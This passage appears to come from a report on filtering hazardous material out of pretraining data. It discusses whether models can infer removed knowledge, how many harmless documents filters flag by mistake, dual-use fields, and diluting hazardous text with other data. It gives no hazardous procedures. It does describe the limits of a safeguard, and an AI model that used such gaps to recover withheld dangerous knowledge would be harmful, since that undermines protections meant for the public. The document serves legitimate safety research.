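Even if a filter removed every hazardous document, a model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from the harmless ones that remain. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can combine hints in this way. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a language model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, with no examples in its prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

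This shows that a model can combine evidence from separate training documents. But the model already knew about Paris and only had to work out which city fitted the distances. The hints also made up the whole fine-tuning set, whereas in pretraining they would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. Reconstructing a laboratory method the model didn't already know would be much harder.

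Research on human language suggests that filtering should work well against arbitrary facts and less well against skills that follow a general pattern. People can form "googled" without having heard it, but nobody could work out "went" from "go". Similarly, a model probably couldn't work out which of several similar mutations has a particular effect if that fact were filtered out. It might still learn how to find out why a reaction failed, because harmless chemistry provides plenty of other examples.

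Maiwald and colleagues tested how well the protein models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much on viral proteins as the unfiltered models did. This estimate is rough, with a range of 13% to 60%, because there were few tests. So some of what larger models learn about other proteins also applies to viruses.

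In experiments so far, models' ability to infer missing knowledge has not cancelled out the effect of filtering. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size in all three studies that measured it, whereas it should have shrunk if larger models could easily infer what was missing. However, the largest of those models had 5 billion parameters, and current commercial models reason far better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from filtered data.

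### Losing useful material

A filter that misses few hazardous documents usually removes many harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier caught 98% of hazardous documents, 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues found no resulting drop in scores on standard tests, but they warn that such tests may miss other effects. Specialists would probably be the first to notice any such effects, since the harmless documents removed by mistake tend to resemble the hazardous ones.

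In some fields the same knowledge is both useful and dangerous. A programmer who wants to repair a security flaw needs to understand how an attacker would exploit it, so a filter that removed the dangerous knowledge would also remove the useful knowledge. With removable modules, developers can give some users access to the knowledge and withhold it from others, but they still have to decide whom to trust.

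Developers can dilute hazardous text with other data instead of deleting it, and Hubble showed that dilution can reduce memorisation of scattered passages. Dilution works better for secrets than for widely documented knowledge. Suppose a leaked document occurs ten times in 100 billion tokens. If developers expand the corpus to a trillion tokens and the leak has not spread, its share falls to a tenth of what it was. But if 10,000 documents in the original corpus explain a well-known method, a corpus ten times as large will contain about 100,000 of them. Their share stays the same, and the model has ten times as many chances to learn the method. Even for secrets, dilution is useful mainly when developers don't know the document is there, because otherwise they could delete it.
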